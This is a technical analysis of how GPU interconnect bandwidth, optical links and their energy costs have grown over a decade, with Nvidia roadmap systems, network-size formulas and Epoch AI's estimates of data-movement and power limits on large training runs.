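Rubin Ultra may bring no increase. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026), in *Nvidia*, expect each package to keep Rubin's 14.4 Tb/s. In March, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia updates data center roadmap with Rosa CPU and stacked Feynman GPUs* (2026) still described a package with four compute dies, which would have halved the bandwidth per die. By June, Nvidia had reportedly dropped that design for a simpler one (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design*). Nvidia has disclosed little about the seventh generation of NVLink, which is due with Rubin Ultra. In November it announced another chip that uses this generation,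 but Lilly (2026), in *NVIDIA Reveals Rubin HPC GPU With NVLink 7*, found few details beyond earlier roadmap teasers.

NVLink bandwidth grew 22.5-fold in ten years, or 37% a year (22.5^(1/10) = 1.37), which means it doubled every 27 months. Scale-out bandwidth grew 41% a year and doubled every 24 months. Chu and colleagues write that both double about every 18 months, which is faster than either did over the decade. Since the H100, each has taken two years to double.

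Other companies' chips have also gained bandwidth, at very different rates. The figures below come from the makers' specifications, halved where a specification adds both directions together.

| Maker | Older chip, one-way scale-up | Newer chip, one-way scale-up | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | TPU v4 (2021), 2.4 Tb/s | Ironwood (2025), 4.8 Tb/s | 2× in four years |
| AMD | MI300X (2023), 3.6 Tb/s | MI455X (2026), 14.4 Tb/s | 4× in three years |
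| Amazon | Trainium2 (2024), 5.1 Tb/s | Trainium3 (2025), 10.2 Tb/s | 2× in one year |

AMD's bandwidth per accelerator grew rapidly and caught up with that of Nvidia's Rubin. Google has put more effort into arithmetic than bandwidth. Its Ironwood chip does about eight times as many 16-bit operations per second as TPU v4 but has only twice the bandwidth.

### How NVLink got faster

NVLink's bandwidth has grown mainly through faster lanes. Each lane sends data in one direction over a pair of copper wires, so until Rubin, a GPU needed a separate pair for each direction of two-way traffic.

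| NVLink generation | GPU | Lanes each way | Speed per lane | Wire pairs per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P100 | 32 | 20 Gb/s | 64 |
| 2 | V100 | 48 | 25 Gb/s | 96 |
| 3 | A100 | 48 | 50 Gb/s | 96 |
| 4 | H100 | 36 | 100 Gb/s | 72 |
| 5 | Blackwell | 36 | 200 Gb/s | 72 |
| 6 | Rubin | 72 | 200 Gb/s | 72 |

Rubin has twice as many lanes on the same number of wires because both ends of each wire pair transmit at once. The two signals add together, so a chip that sends signal *A* while signal *B* arrives receives *A* + *B*. Because the chip generates *A*, a circuit called a hybrid can add an inverted copy of it to the received signal, leaving *B*.

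The copy has to match very closely, and Chu and colleagues explain that a slight delay in producing it can make the link fail. Chip designers already used the method between dies less than 5 mm apart, and Nvidia has extended it to copper links at least a metre long. The alternative was to double the number of cables in the back of the rack from about 5,000 to 10,000, and the first 5,000 had already caused reliability problems. But the new links tolerate less signal loss, so Nvidia needed switch boards with 32 layers and better insulating material.

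An NVLink switch chip handles 28.8 Tb/s each way in both the Blackwell and Rubin generations. Each Rubin GPU needs 14.4 Tb/s each way, so a rack of 72 needs 72 × 14.4 / 28.8 = 36 switch chips, twice as many as 72 Blackwell GPUs need. Patel and colleagues say that all the evidence from suppliers points to the same switch capacity in the next generation, but they find that illogical and suspect the capacity will double.

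### Ten years of optics

Optics and the switches they plug into have gained speed at a similar rate to GPUs. The years below are approximate because companies often announce a product a year or more before shipping it in volume.

| Volume shipment | Optics | Power | Energy per bit | Largest Ethernet switch chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 100 Gb/s pluggable | 3.5 W | 35 pJ | 3.2 Tb/s |
| 2020 | 400 Gb/s pluggable | 10 W | 25 pJ | 12.8–25.6 Tb/s |
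| 2023 | 800 Gb/s pluggable | 16–17 W | 20–21 pJ | 51.2 Tb/s |
| 2026 | 1.6 Tb/s pluggable | 30 W | 19 pJ | 102.4 Tb/s |
| 2026 | Co-packaged, per 800 Gb/s | 4–5 W | 5–6 pJ | 102.4 Tb/s |

The power figures for 100 and 400 Gb/s are typical ratings for modules that reach at least 500 metres. The 800 Gb/s and co-packaged figures come from Patel and colleagues, and the 30 W figure comes from Huang.

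Between 2016 and 2026, module speed grew 16-fold, or 32% a year. Switch chip capacity grew 32-fold, or 41% a year, exactly as fast as scale-out bandwidth per GPU. The largest switch chip could therefore serve 64 GPUs at their full rate in both 2016 (3.2 Tb/s / 0.05 Tb/s) and 2026 (102.4 Tb/s / 1.6 Tb/s).

Energy per bit fell by a factor of only 1.9, or about 6% a year. The drop was small partly because 100 Gb/s modules sent two-level signals at 25 Gb/s per lane and did not need a DSP. Makers added one when they moved to four levels and faster lanes, and it used much of the energy they had saved elsewhere. The improvement is even smaller when measured from the most efficient short-range modules of 2016, which used about 25 pJ/bit.

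### The condition for a constant share of power

Optics can become more efficient and still take a growing share of a cluster's power. In a network with *L* layers of optical links, the optics use *P* = 2 × *L* × *e* × *B* watts per accelerator, where *e* is energy per bit and *B* is bandwidth. Dividing by the accelerator's own power, *W*, gives the optics' power as a fraction of the accelerator's:

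*P* / *W* = 2 × *L* × *e* × (*B* / *W*)

With a fixed number of layers, this ratio stays constant only if energy per bit falls by the same factor as bandwidth per watt of accelerator power, *B* / *W*, rises. Doubling the bandwidth leaves the ratio unchanged if the accelerator's power also doubles. GPU power has risen from 300 W to as much as 2,300 W, so energy per bit needs to fall by a much smaller factor than bandwidth rises.

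| | P100, 2016 | Rubin at 2,300 W, 2026 | Change | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale-out bandwidth per watt | 0.17 Gb/s | 0.70 Gb/s | × 4.2 | +15% |
| NVLink bandwidth per watt | 2.1 Gb/s | 6.3 Gb/s | × 2.9 | +11% |
| Pluggables' energy per bit | 35 pJ | 19 pJ | ÷ 1.9 | −6% |

The energy per bit of pluggable optics has fallen only half as fast as the 13% a year needed to keep up with scale-out bandwidth per watt. In a three-layer network, the optics for a P100 would have used 2 × 3 × 35 × 0.05 = 10.5 W, or 3.5% of the GPU's power. For Rubin, they use 180 W, which is 7.8% of the GPU's power, or 10% at its lower power setting.

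Nearly all of that rise happened before 2020. The 400 Gb/s-class optics for an A100, at 25 pJ/bit, needed 30 W, already 7.5% of the GPU's 400 W. Since then, GPU power has grown almost as fast as scale-out bandwidth, and modest improvements in the energy per bit of pluggable optics have been nearly enough to hold that percentage steady.

Co-packaged switches would cut the 180 W to 75 W, including the pluggable that remains on the network card. That is 3.3% of the GPU's power, about the same share as in 2016. Counterpoint Research expects Rubin's network cards to use linear pluggables, which could save perhaps another 15 W. But the saving from co-packaging depends on operators buying the new switches, and Chu and colleagues expect the version of Nvidia's latest Ethernet switch with ordinary pluggables to be more common.

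Replacing copper with pluggable optics in the scale-up network is even less practical now than ten years ago. Pluggables would have used 45 W per P100, or 15% of the GPU's power, and would use 540 W per Rubin GPU, or 23%. Co-packaged optics at 5.5 pJ/bit would use 158 W per Rubin GPU, or 7%.

### Copper and light in Nvidia's next systems

Nvidia plans to use optical links for NVLink first between racks, in systems called NVL576 and NVL1152. These names can mislead because Nvidia switched from counting dies to counting packages, which changed what older names mean.

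| Name | Meaning in 2025 | Meaning in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NVL144 | 72 Rubin packages with two dies each | 144 Rubin Ultra packages |
| NVL576 | 144 Rubin Ultra packages with four dies each, in one rack | 576 Rubin Ultra packages in eight racks |
| NVL1152 | 288 packages in one rack, a variant that Nvidia had not announced | 1,152 Feynman packages in eight racks |

NVL1152 differs from the Vera Rubin POD, although both have 1,152 GPUs. NVIDIA describes the POD as 40 racks of several kinds joined by a scale-out network, so each of its NVLink domains still contains 72 GPUs.

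In NVL576, copper connects each GPU to a first layer of NVLink switches in its own rack, and optical links run from those to a second layer. For NVL1152, Nvidia would do the same with eight Kyber racks, a denser design that holds 144 GPUs. Patel and colleagues list the likely systems:

| System | Generation | Links inside the rack | Links between racks |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVL72 | Rubin, Rubin Ultra, Feynman | Copper | None |
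| NVL144 | Rubin Ultra, Feynman | Copper | None |
| NVL288 | Rubin Ultra (a concept, not announced) | Copper | Copper, between two adjacent racks |
| NVL576 | Rubin Ultra | Copper | Optical |
| NVL1152 | Feynman | Copper, but disputed | Optical |

If the second layer of NVL576 has full bandwidth, each GPU needs 14.4 Tb/s of optical capacity in each direction, with an optical engine at each end of every link. With co-packaged optics, that takes 158 W per GPU, the same as replacing all the copper inside a single rack with optics would take per GPU. The optics for all eight racks would use about 91 kW, or 5% of the racks' power if each draws 220 kW. Pluggables at 19 pJ/bit would use 311 kW, or 18%.

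Nvidia has built a working prototype, called Polyphe, from Blackwell racks. Patel and colleagues say it uses pluggable optical transceivers, though they judged an earlier pluggable version far too expensive to sell. Counterpoint Research expects the commercial product to use a special NVLink switch tray with micro-ring modulators and external lasers.

Accounts of Feynman disagree about how close to the GPU its optical links will come. NVIDIA mentions optical links only between the racks of NVL1152. According to Patel and colleagues, Huang told financial analysts that the system would be "all CPO", but their own base case keeps copper between the GPUs and the first switches. In its live coverage of Huang's keynote, NVIDIA (2026) promised versions of Kyber with copper and with co-packaged optics. Counterpoint Research goes furthest and expects photonics in the GPU package.

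Optics between racks allow more GPUs in a domain, but copper still sets the bandwidth of each GPU as long as it carries the data out of the GPU. Kyber's schedule is in doubt. *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (James, 2026) relays a SemiAnalysis report of problems with the rack's central circuit board.

### The Optical Compute Interconnect agreement

If optical links reach the GPU, several suppliers will have to make parts that fit together. In March 2026, a group of companies including Nvidia and Broadcom launched the Optical Compute Interconnect (OCI) agreement for that purpose. According to Counterpoint Research, it covers the electrical interface, the packaging and the colours of light, with four colours in the first generation and eight in the second. The agreement leaves the rules for exchanging data to each company, so Nvidia can keep NVLink proprietary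 while buying lasers and optical engines from others.

The plan starts at 200 Gb/s per fibre and aims for 3.2 Tb/s. Four colours sharing 200 Gb/s would run at 50 Gb/s each, so the first generation uses slower, more efficient lanes. Reaching 3.2 Tb/s would require faster colours as well as more of them, since eight colours would need 400 Gb/s each and sixteen would need 200 Gb/s each.

Rubin's 14.4 Tb/s would need 72 fibres in each direction at the starting rate, but only five at 3.2 Tb/s per fibre. If NVLink bandwidth keeps growing 37% a year, the agreement's planned 16-fold gain per fibre would accommodate about nine years of growth without more fibres, provided suppliers can deliver each step on time.

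Some vendors already offer designs with more bandwidth than Nvidia's GPUs use. *Scaling Inference Prefill with High-Radix Photonic Interconnects*, a Lightmatter presentation by Madhavan, Carson and colleagues (2026), describes two co-packaged engines that would give an accelerator 112 Tb/s in total, or 56 Tb/s in each direction. That is nearly four times Rubin's NVLink bandwidth. At its past rate of growth, NVLink would reach that level in about 2031.

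### A petabyte per second, divided by the GPUs

Chen (2026), in *Nvidia CPO roadmap positions TSMC COUPE for next AI infrastructure wave*, gives a widely repeated figure: bandwidth per rack will rise from about 130 TB/s with Blackwell to more than 1 PB/s with Feynman. This increase of at least 7.7 times overstates the growth per accelerator, because the number of GPUs sharing the bandwidth will probably change as well.

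| GPUs sharing 1 PB/s | Two-way bandwidth per GPU | One-way bandwidth per GPU | Compared with Blackwell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 13.9 TB/s | 56 Tb/s | 7.7× |
| 144 | 6.9 TB/s | 28 Tb/s | 3.9× |
| 576 | 1.7 TB/s | 7 Tb/s | About the same |

The 144-GPU case fits best. Doubling Rubin's bandwidth gives each GPU 28.8 Tb/s one-way, or 7.2 TB/s two-way, so 144 GPUs would have 1.04 PB/s, just over the reported figure. Bandwidth per GPU would then have quadrupled in the four years since Blackwell, and doubling the number of GPUs in the rack would supply the remaining factor of two. If the petabyte figure instead describes a system of eight 72-GPU racks, bandwidth per GPU would not have grown.

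Even 28.8 Tb/s would be hard to reach with copper inside the rack. Patel and colleagues say that Nvidia has been unable to double the speed of its electrical lanes again, and sending data both ways on one wire can double bandwidth only once. At Rubin's lane speed, each GPU would need 144 wire pairs instead of 72. Nvidia will therefore have to use far more copper, make its lanes faster, or place optics closer to the GPU than Patel and colleagues assume in their base case.

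Such roadmap figures can also shrink. In 2025 Nvidia quoted 1.5 PB/s for a Rubin Ultra rack with 144 packages. Patel and colleagues now expect 3.6 TB/s per package, which would give the same number of packages 0.52 PB/s in total.

### What the roadmap asks of optics by 2030

The table below assumes that Feynman doubles both kinds of bandwidth in 2028. Nvidia's published roadmap ends there, so the 2030 column assumes another doubling. It starts from co-packaged optics at 5.5 pJ/bit and shows how far energy per bit must fall to keep the optics' power in proportion to the GPU's.

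| | 2026 | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth per GPU, relative to Rubin | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| GPU power, if it keeps growing 23% a year | 2,300 W | 3,460 W | 5,200 W |
| Energy per bit required | 5.5 pJ | 4.1 pJ | 3.1 pJ |
| Energy per bit required if GPU power stays at 2,300 W | 5.5 pJ | 2.8 pJ | 1.4 pJ |

If GPU power keeps rising, the requirement for 2028 looks within reach, since Thürmer and colleagues already put the newest co-packaged engines at 4.4 pJ/bit. For 2030, suppliers would need something like the 2.3 pJ/bit projected in the Lightmatter comparison for its optics and laser. The requirement in the last row is much harder to meet. Only laboratory engines have reached 1.4 pJ/bit so far, and GPU power could well level off if racks become too hot to cool or operators choose lower power settings.

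Pluggables starting from 19 pJ/bit would have to reach 14 pJ/bit by 2028 and 11 by 2030 on the same power trend. If they keep improving by 6% a year, as they have so far, they would reach only about 17 and 15. Linear pluggables, at roughly 12 to 13 pJ/bit, would meet the 2028 target but not the 2030 one. If an operator stayed with ordinary pluggables, the power used by optics would still rise only gradually, from 7.8% of GPU power in 2026 to about 11% in 2030.

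### Arithmetic has grown faster than bandwidth

An older and better-known analysis compares bandwidth with arithmetic throughput instead of power. *AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami et al., 2024) reports that over 20 years of server hardware, peak arithmetic throughput grew 3.0-fold every two years, while memory bandwidth grew 1.6-fold and interconnect bandwidth 1.4-fold. Over the full period, arithmetic throughput grew about 60,000-fold and interconnect bandwidth about 30-fold. The interconnect data include PCIe, the general-purpose connection inside servers, as well as NVLink.

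Madhavan and colleagues present a more recent comparison, in which GPU arithmetic grew 2,358-fold in ten years and NVLink bandwidth grew 22-fold. The 2,358 figure matches 50 petaflops divided by 21.2 teraflops, which are Rubin's rating for 4-bit numbers and the P100's rating for 16-bit numbers. This comparison overstates the gap in two ways. Chu and colleagues explain that Rubin approaches 50 petaflops only when the data contain many zeros, and that its rating is otherwise 35 petaflops. The same link also carries four times as many numbers when software exchanges them in 4-bit rather than 16-bit format.

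Using 16-bit arithmetic throughout gives a fairer comparison:

| | Total growth | Growth every two years |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, Gholami and colleagues (20 years) | 60,000× | 3.0× |
| Interconnect, Gholami and colleagues (20 years) | 30× | 1.4× |
| FP16 arithmetic, P100 to Rubin (10 years) | 189× | 2.9× |
| NVLink, P100 to Rubin (10 years) | 22.5× | 1.9× |
| Scale-out network, P100 to Rubin (10 years) | 32× | 2.0× |

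Arithmetic throughput has kept growing at its old rate, while the bandwidth of NVLink and the scale-out network has grown clearly faster than the old rate for interconnect. At the rates Gholami and colleagues found, the ratio of arithmetic throughput to interconnect bandwidth would rise 45-fold in ten years. Between the P100 and Rubin, the ratio of arithmetic throughput to NVLink bandwidth rose 8-fold.

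The gap between 16-bit arithmetic and bandwidth has stopped widening since the H100, because arithmetic, NVLink and scale-out bandwidth have all grown fourfold. But Nvidia has concentrated on smaller number formats, as AI developers increasingly use them. Rubin is nearly nine times as fast as the H100 in 8-bit arithmetic, so a model running in that format has less than half the bandwidth per operation it had four years earlier. Optics did not cause this shortfall in the scale-up network, because every NVLink generation in the comparison ran over copper.

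## How many accelerators a network can join, and how much bandwidth training needs

The number of accelerators an operator can connect depends on how many ports each switch has and how many layers of switches the operator will pay for. Too little bandwidth per operation slows a cluster down but doesn't limit that number.

### The largest full-bandwidth network

Patel and colleagues give a formula for the largest network in which every accelerator can send at its full rate to any other. With *L* layers of switches that have *k* ports each, it joins

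2 × (*k*/2)^*L* accelerators.

A single switch with *k* ports can join *k* accelerators. In a two-layer network, each bottom switch connects half its ports to accelerators and half to the layer above, so as much data can leave it as enters. A top switch has no layer above it, so it can use all *k* ports to reach *k* different bottom switches. The network therefore has at most *k* bottom switches with *k*/2 accelerators each, for a total of *k* × *k*/2 = 2 × (*k*/2)² accelerators. Each further layer multiplies the maximum by *k*/2.

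| Ports per switch | One layer | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 128 | 8,192 | 524,288 |
| 512 | 512 | 131,072 | 33.6 million |

Patel and colleagues' model cluster averages 2,175 W per GPU. At that rate, 33.6 million GPUs would draw about 73 GW, so electricity supply would limit a cluster's size long before the number of network ports did.

Each added layer requires more switches as well as more optical power. A full network with *L* layers of *k*-port switches needs (2*L* − 1)/*k* switches per accelerator, so a third layer raises that number by two-thirds and a fourth by another 40%. The formula matches Lambda's example, in which 41,472 GPUs on three layers of 144-port switches need 5 × 41,472/144 = 1,440 switches.

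Operators can often avoid the third layer by dividing each switch into more, slower ports. *Marvell Brings Radix, Low Latency, And Bandwidth To Bear With Teralynx T100* (Morgan, 2026) describes a new switch chip with 512 lanes of 200 Gb/s, which can be configured as 128 ports at 800 Gb/s or 512 ports at 200 Gb/s. With the slower ports, an operator splits each GPU's 800 Gb/s into four links and builds four separate two-layer networks, called planes. Each plane reaches all 131,072 GPUs and carries a quarter of the traffic.

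Four planes need 4 × 3/512 = 3/128 switches per GPU, 40% fewer than the 5/128 needed for three layers of 800 Gb/s ports. Nvidia claims the same 40% saving for its multiplane design, according to 张, in *AI基础设施军备竞赛加速*. *OCP Summit 2026* (Sunkad and Baldonado, 2026) describes a similar network at Meta. The drawbacks are more complicated cabling and the need to spread traffic evenly over the planes. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (Silberstein, 2026) reports that Nvidia's version reached 98% of the theoretical data rate, and that latency rose by only 7% when 10% of the links between switches failed.

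The number of ports is a firmer limit in the scale-up network, where designers prefer a single layer of switches to keep delays short. Even if each GPU sends only one lane to each switch, a single layer of 512-lane switches can join at most 512 GPUs. A larger domain needs a second layer, which Nvidia plans for NVL576.

### What accelerators send each other during training

In each training step, a model processes a batch of text, divided into tokens (words or parts of words). The accelerators then calculate gradients, which show how to adjust each of the model's parameters, and update the parameters. Engineers can split this work among accelerators in four ways, each of which produces different network traffic.

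The formulas below, from *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024), give the total amount of data that the accelerators receive in one step, counted in numbers rather than bytes. *N* is the number of parameters, *b* the number of tokens in the batch, *m* the number of layers and *d* the model's width (how many numbers represent each token).

| Method | How it splits the work | What accelerators exchange | Traffic per step |
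|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism, *D* ways | Each copy of the model processes part of the batch | Gradients, once per step | 2*N*(*D* − 1) |
| Tensor parallelism, *T* ways | Each accelerator holds a slice of every layer | Partial results, several times per layer | About 4*bmd*(*T* − 1) for small *T* |
| Pipeline parallelism, *P* ways | Each accelerator holds a few whole layers | Results at each boundary between stages | 2*bd*(*P* − 1) |
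| Expert parallelism | Each accelerator holds some of the model's specialised "experts" | Tokens, at every layer | About 2*bmd* with one expert per token |

Suppose an operator trains a model the size of OpenAI's GPT-3 on 4,096 GB300 GPUs, using 64-way data, 8-way pipeline and 8-way tensor parallelism. The model has 175 billion parameters, 96 layers and a width of 12,288, and each batch contains 4 million tokens. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* lists the same parallelism split for Falcon-180B.

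Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, or 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations per step. At 40% of its peak speed, each GPU would finish its share in about one second. With two bytes per number, the traffic is:

| Traffic | Received by each GPU per step | Time on the scale-out network (0.8 Tb/s) | Time on NVLink (7.2 Tb/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor | 65 GB | 0.65 s | 0.07 s |
| Data (gradients) | 11 GB | 0.11 s | 0.01 s |
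| Pipeline | 0.3 GB | 0.003 s | Under 0.001 s |

Tensor traffic is the largest and the hardest to overlap with computation, because the next calculation usually has to wait for it, so engineers keep it on NVLink. Gradient traffic is easier to overlap. The GPUs calculate gradients from the last layer back to the first, and they can send those of the last layers while still working on the earlier ones. This backward pass takes about two-thirds of the computing time, or 0.7 seconds here, so the 0.11-second gradient exchange can happen almost entirely during it. The exchange would still fit if the scale-out network ran at a quarter of its speed.

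This slack disappears if the operator adds GPUs without enlarging the batch. With ten times as many copies of the model, each GPU has a tenth of the computing to do and finishes in 0.1 seconds, but it still has to receive 11 GB of gradients, so the exchange takes longer than the computing. *Characterizing the Efficiency of Distributed Training* (2025) modelled this problem for a 175-billion-parameter model on up to about 8,000 GPUs. With 100 Gb/s links, the ideal speed-up from adding GPUs was up to 9.7 times the modelled speed-up.

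A batch ten times as large would restore the balance, but larger batches eventually stop helping. Each step averages the gradient over the whole batch, and beyond a "critical batch size" the average is already so accurate that more data barely improves it. The size of the largest possible training run depends more on how quickly the critical batch size grows with model size than on any improvement in optics.

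### The data-movement limits that Epoch AI found

Erdil, a researcher at Epoch AI, and Schneider-Joseph asked how large a three-month training run could be before GPUs sat idle waiting for data. They wrote a simulator that takes a training run of a given size and works out the model's shape and batch size from published trends. It then tries every way of splitting the work to find the smallest cluster that can finish in time. They set their threshold at the run size where the GPUs' efficiency falls below 80% of what a single GPU achieves.

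For H100s with 400 Gb/s of scale-out bandwidth each, that threshold was 2 × 10²⁸ operations for an ordinary (dense) model and 7 × 10²⁸ for a mixture-of-experts model. The dense threshold was higher for the A100, at 3 × 10²⁸, because arithmetic speed increased more than bandwidth from the A100 to the H100. A three-month run of 2 × 10²⁸ operations would need about 6.5 million H100s running at 40% of peak speed.

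The model leaves out hardware failures and assumes that work divides evenly among experts, so real clusters might become inefficient sooner. However, crossing the threshold only means that each added GPU contributes less, so an operator willing to waste some computing power could keep adding them.

Latency, the delay before a message arrives however short it is, sets a harder limit. A model's layers have to run in order, and so do its training steps. If each layer needs four multiplications per step and each multiplication takes at least *t* seconds, including the exchange that follows, a step can't take less than 4*mt*. Training on 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb, takes 20*N*/*b* steps. A run of length *T*ᵣ can therefore train at most

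*N* = *T*ᵣ × *b* / (80 × *m* × *t*) parameters.

Epoch AI assumes a three-month run, a batch of 4 million tokens, 120 layers and a delay of 9 microseconds. Under these assumptions, the largest model that could be trained has about 400 trillion parameters and would take about 2 × 10³¹ operations to train. Adding more GPUs would not raise this limit.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph then changed bandwidth and latency separately:

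| Hardware | Threshold for efficient training, dense model |
|---|---|
| H100 as sold | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| All delays cut tenfold | 1 × 10²⁹ |
| NVLink bandwidth between all GPUs | 4 × 10²⁹ |
| NVLink bandwidth and delays cut tenfold | 5 × 10³¹ |
| Unlimited network bandwidth and delays cut tenfold | 9 × 10³¹ |

Connecting every GPU to every other at NVLink bandwidth would take a great deal of optics and would raise the threshold 20-fold. But once bandwidth reaches that level and delays are short, even unlimited bandwidth would less than double the threshold.

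Better optics can do little to shorten the delays. About half of the 9 microseconds is the minimum time a GPU takes to start and finish a small multiplication, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph measured at 4.5 microseconds on an A100. Light takes about 5 nanoseconds to travel through a metre of fibre, so a 50-metre link adds only 0.25 microseconds, whatever its bandwidth. The rest of the delay comes mainly from network cards, switches and software.

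The results depend heavily on batch size. The baseline assumes that the critical batch size grows slowly, as the sixth root of a training run's total computation. If it grows at the faster rate published by the AI company DeepSeek, the threshold for efficient training rises to 3 × 10³³ operations, five orders of magnitude above the baseline. The researchers expect better interconnects to raise the threshold by at most about two orders of magnitude.

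*Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024) was last revised on 13 November 2024, and Epoch AI's later work has changed the batch-size assumption. Its article on the study uses a newer measurement that raises the threshold from 2 × 10²⁸ to about 3 × 10³⁰. In 2025, Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* used even newer research to extrapolate a critical batch size of an estimated 1.1 billion tokens for a very large run, 275 times the 4 million in the latency calculation. The largest batch DeepSeek used for V3 was 63 million tokens.

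### How operators can manage with less bandwidth

Epoch AI applied that batch size to a hypothetical 10 GW training run spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States, connected by a 4,800 km ring of fibre. The model has 72 trillion parameters, and each training step takes 4.8 seconds. At two bytes per parameter, every link in the ring has to carry 144 TB per step. At 6 petabits per second, the transfer takes 192 milliseconds, and delays along the ring bring the total to about 220 milliseconds. The exchange would lengthen training by less than 5% even if none of it overlapped with computing.

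Epoch AI estimates that the network between the sites would cost $410 million, against about $90 billion for the data centres and $150 billion for the servers. Companies already train across sites on a smaller scale. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby data-centre buildings, and Nvidia tested a 340-billion-parameter model on two data centres 1,000 km apart. Sunkad and Baldonado describe a petabit-scale layer that joins Meta's sites.

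The example also shows why the upper layers of a network can have much less bandwidth than the lower ones. The smallest of the 23 sites has about 1,530 racks, which could send 44 Pb/s if every GPU used its full scale-out bandwidth. Its two links to neighbouring sites carry 12 Pb/s in total, about a quarter of that. They can carry less because the GPUs within a site first add up their gradients and send only the sum to other sites. The same method works between groups of racks inside a building. Switches that add the gradients can roughly halve the data each GPU has to receive.

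Sites can also exchange data less often. DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, lets each site train its own copy of the model for about 500 steps before the sites combine their changes. In Epoch AI's example, an exchange every 500 steps could take two minutes and still add only 5% to the training time. Each link would then need about 10 Tb/s instead of 6,000 Tb/s. But the copies diverge between exchanges, which can make training less effective, especially with many sites.

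Compression makes each exchange smaller rather than reducing the number of exchanges. Sending gradients as 4-bit rather than 16-bit numbers cuts the traffic by three-quarters but introduces rounding errors. Such methods matter most on ordinary internet connections. Epoch AI calculates that in one second, a 10 Gb/s line could send the gradients of a model with only 560 million parameters. *Taming Latency and Bandwidth* (2025) measured how training throughput for GPT-2, a small language model, fell on four single-GPU machines as bandwidth decreased and delay increased.

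Much of today's AI development needs less communication than these examples, which cover only pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Epoch AI expects that developers would use much of a 10 GW cluster's computing for synthetic data generation and reinforcement learning, where many copies of a model can work almost independently.

Optical circuit switches offer another saving. Amir, Krebs and colleagues (2026) point out in *ACOS* that a GPU usually takes part in only one kind of exchange at a time, and that most kinds need only a simple pattern of links, such as a ring for gradients or a line for a pipeline. Their design gives each GPU a small optical switch that selects the right pattern for each phase of a training step, so the network never has to connect every GPU to every other at once.

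In their simulations, even the most expensive version cost 27% less than ordinary switches for 4,000 GPUs and 19% less for 32,000. It trained five of six models as fast as an ideal switched network. The exception, Qwen-2, is unusually sensitive to network performance. The design also has a size limit, because light weakens in each optical switch and can pass through only a few before it needs a transceiver.

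### Workloads that need larger scale-up domains

Traffic is much harder to reduce in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few specialised parts of the model, called experts. If the model in the earlier example had experts spread over many GPUs and used one expert per token at each layer, each GPU would receive about 4.6 GB of expert traffic per step. With eight experts per token, it would receive at least 37 GB, which would take 0.37 seconds on the scale-out network and 0.04 seconds on NVLink. The next layer can't start without the experts' results, so engineers can't delay this exchange until the end of the step as they can with gradients.

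*X-MoE* (2025) measured these exchanges on Frontier, a supercomputer with up to 256 GPUs per rack. The average time barely changed between 32 and 256 GPUs but rose sharply beyond that. With 512 or 1,024 GPUs, some exchanges took more than half a second. The researchers suspected congestion between racks, partly from other users' jobs, and limited each group of experts to 256 GPUs. A cluster running a single job might do better, but the result illustrates the advantage of keeping all of a model's experts in one domain.

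Larger domains also help when a trained model writes long answers. To produce each new token, the GPUs must read the model's parameters and stored data about the preceding text from memory. Ding and Diep (2025) calculate that an H100 can do about 295 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. Generating tokens one at a time needs far fewer operations per byte, so reading memory takes most of the time. Spreading the model over more GPUs lets them read different parts at once.

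For example, eight H100s would need about 19 milliseconds to read 500 GB of parameters, and 72 would need about 2 milliseconds. But if the model has 100 layers and the GPUs exchange results twice per layer, at about 10 microseconds per exchange, the exchanges add another 2 milliseconds. With 576 GPUs, the reading time would fall to 0.3 milliseconds, but the exchanges would still take at least about 2 milliseconds. A 576-GPU domain would therefore write each answer less than twice as fast as a 72-GPU domain, although it could serve more users at once and hold more of their text in memory.

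Ding and Diep, who work for Celestial AI, simulated an optical system that links up to 16 accelerators to shared memory. For a trillion-parameter model, they projected up to seven times the throughput of GPUs joined by NVLink. Much of that gain may come from the memory, since the system adds as much as 32 TB.

### Ports, electricity and chips

The largest clusters of late 2026 need about a gigawatt of power. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) describes one of them, which Meta is building in phases. A gigawatt is enough for about 460,000 GPUs at 2,175 W each, or about 330,000 Rubin GPUs at 220 kW per rack. Three layers of ordinary 128-port switches can connect either number of GPUs.

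| Point of comparison | Accelerators | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Two layers of 512-port switches | 131,072 | 0.3 GW |
| One gigawatt at a single site | About 460,000 | 1 GW |
| Three layers of 128-port switches | 524,288 | 1.1 GW |
| Epoch AI's imaginary run over 23 sites | 3.7 million | 10 GW |
| Data-movement threshold for a dense model on H100s | About 6.5 million | 4.5 GW for the chips alone |
| Three layers of 512-port switches | 33.6 million | 73 GW |

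A single site runs out of power much sooner than the network runs out of ports. The head of NextEra, the largest American utility, said that some sites could readily support 1 GW but that 5 GW would "take some work", according to Epoch AI. Requests to connect more than 200 MW to the grid take over 55 months to process. In April 2025, Epoch AI projected that the leading cluster of June 2030 would need 2 million chips, $200 billion and 9 GW. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reported that Epoch AI considered power the hardest of the three to obtain.

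Companies can get around a site's power limit by linking several sites, and then the supply of chips becomes more important. The hypothetical 10 GW cluster would have had roughly as much computing power as all the AI chips in use in October 2025. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* also concludes that chips would limit a national project before energy did, if the government could requisition power from nearby plants. *Nvidia tackles AI factory scaling bottlenecks with open rack designs* (Dotson, 2026) quotes Joe DeLaere of Nvidia, who said in October 2026 that the real bottleneck was "how fast the world can manufacture and deploy AI factories". He was promoting standard rack designs meant to speed up that work.

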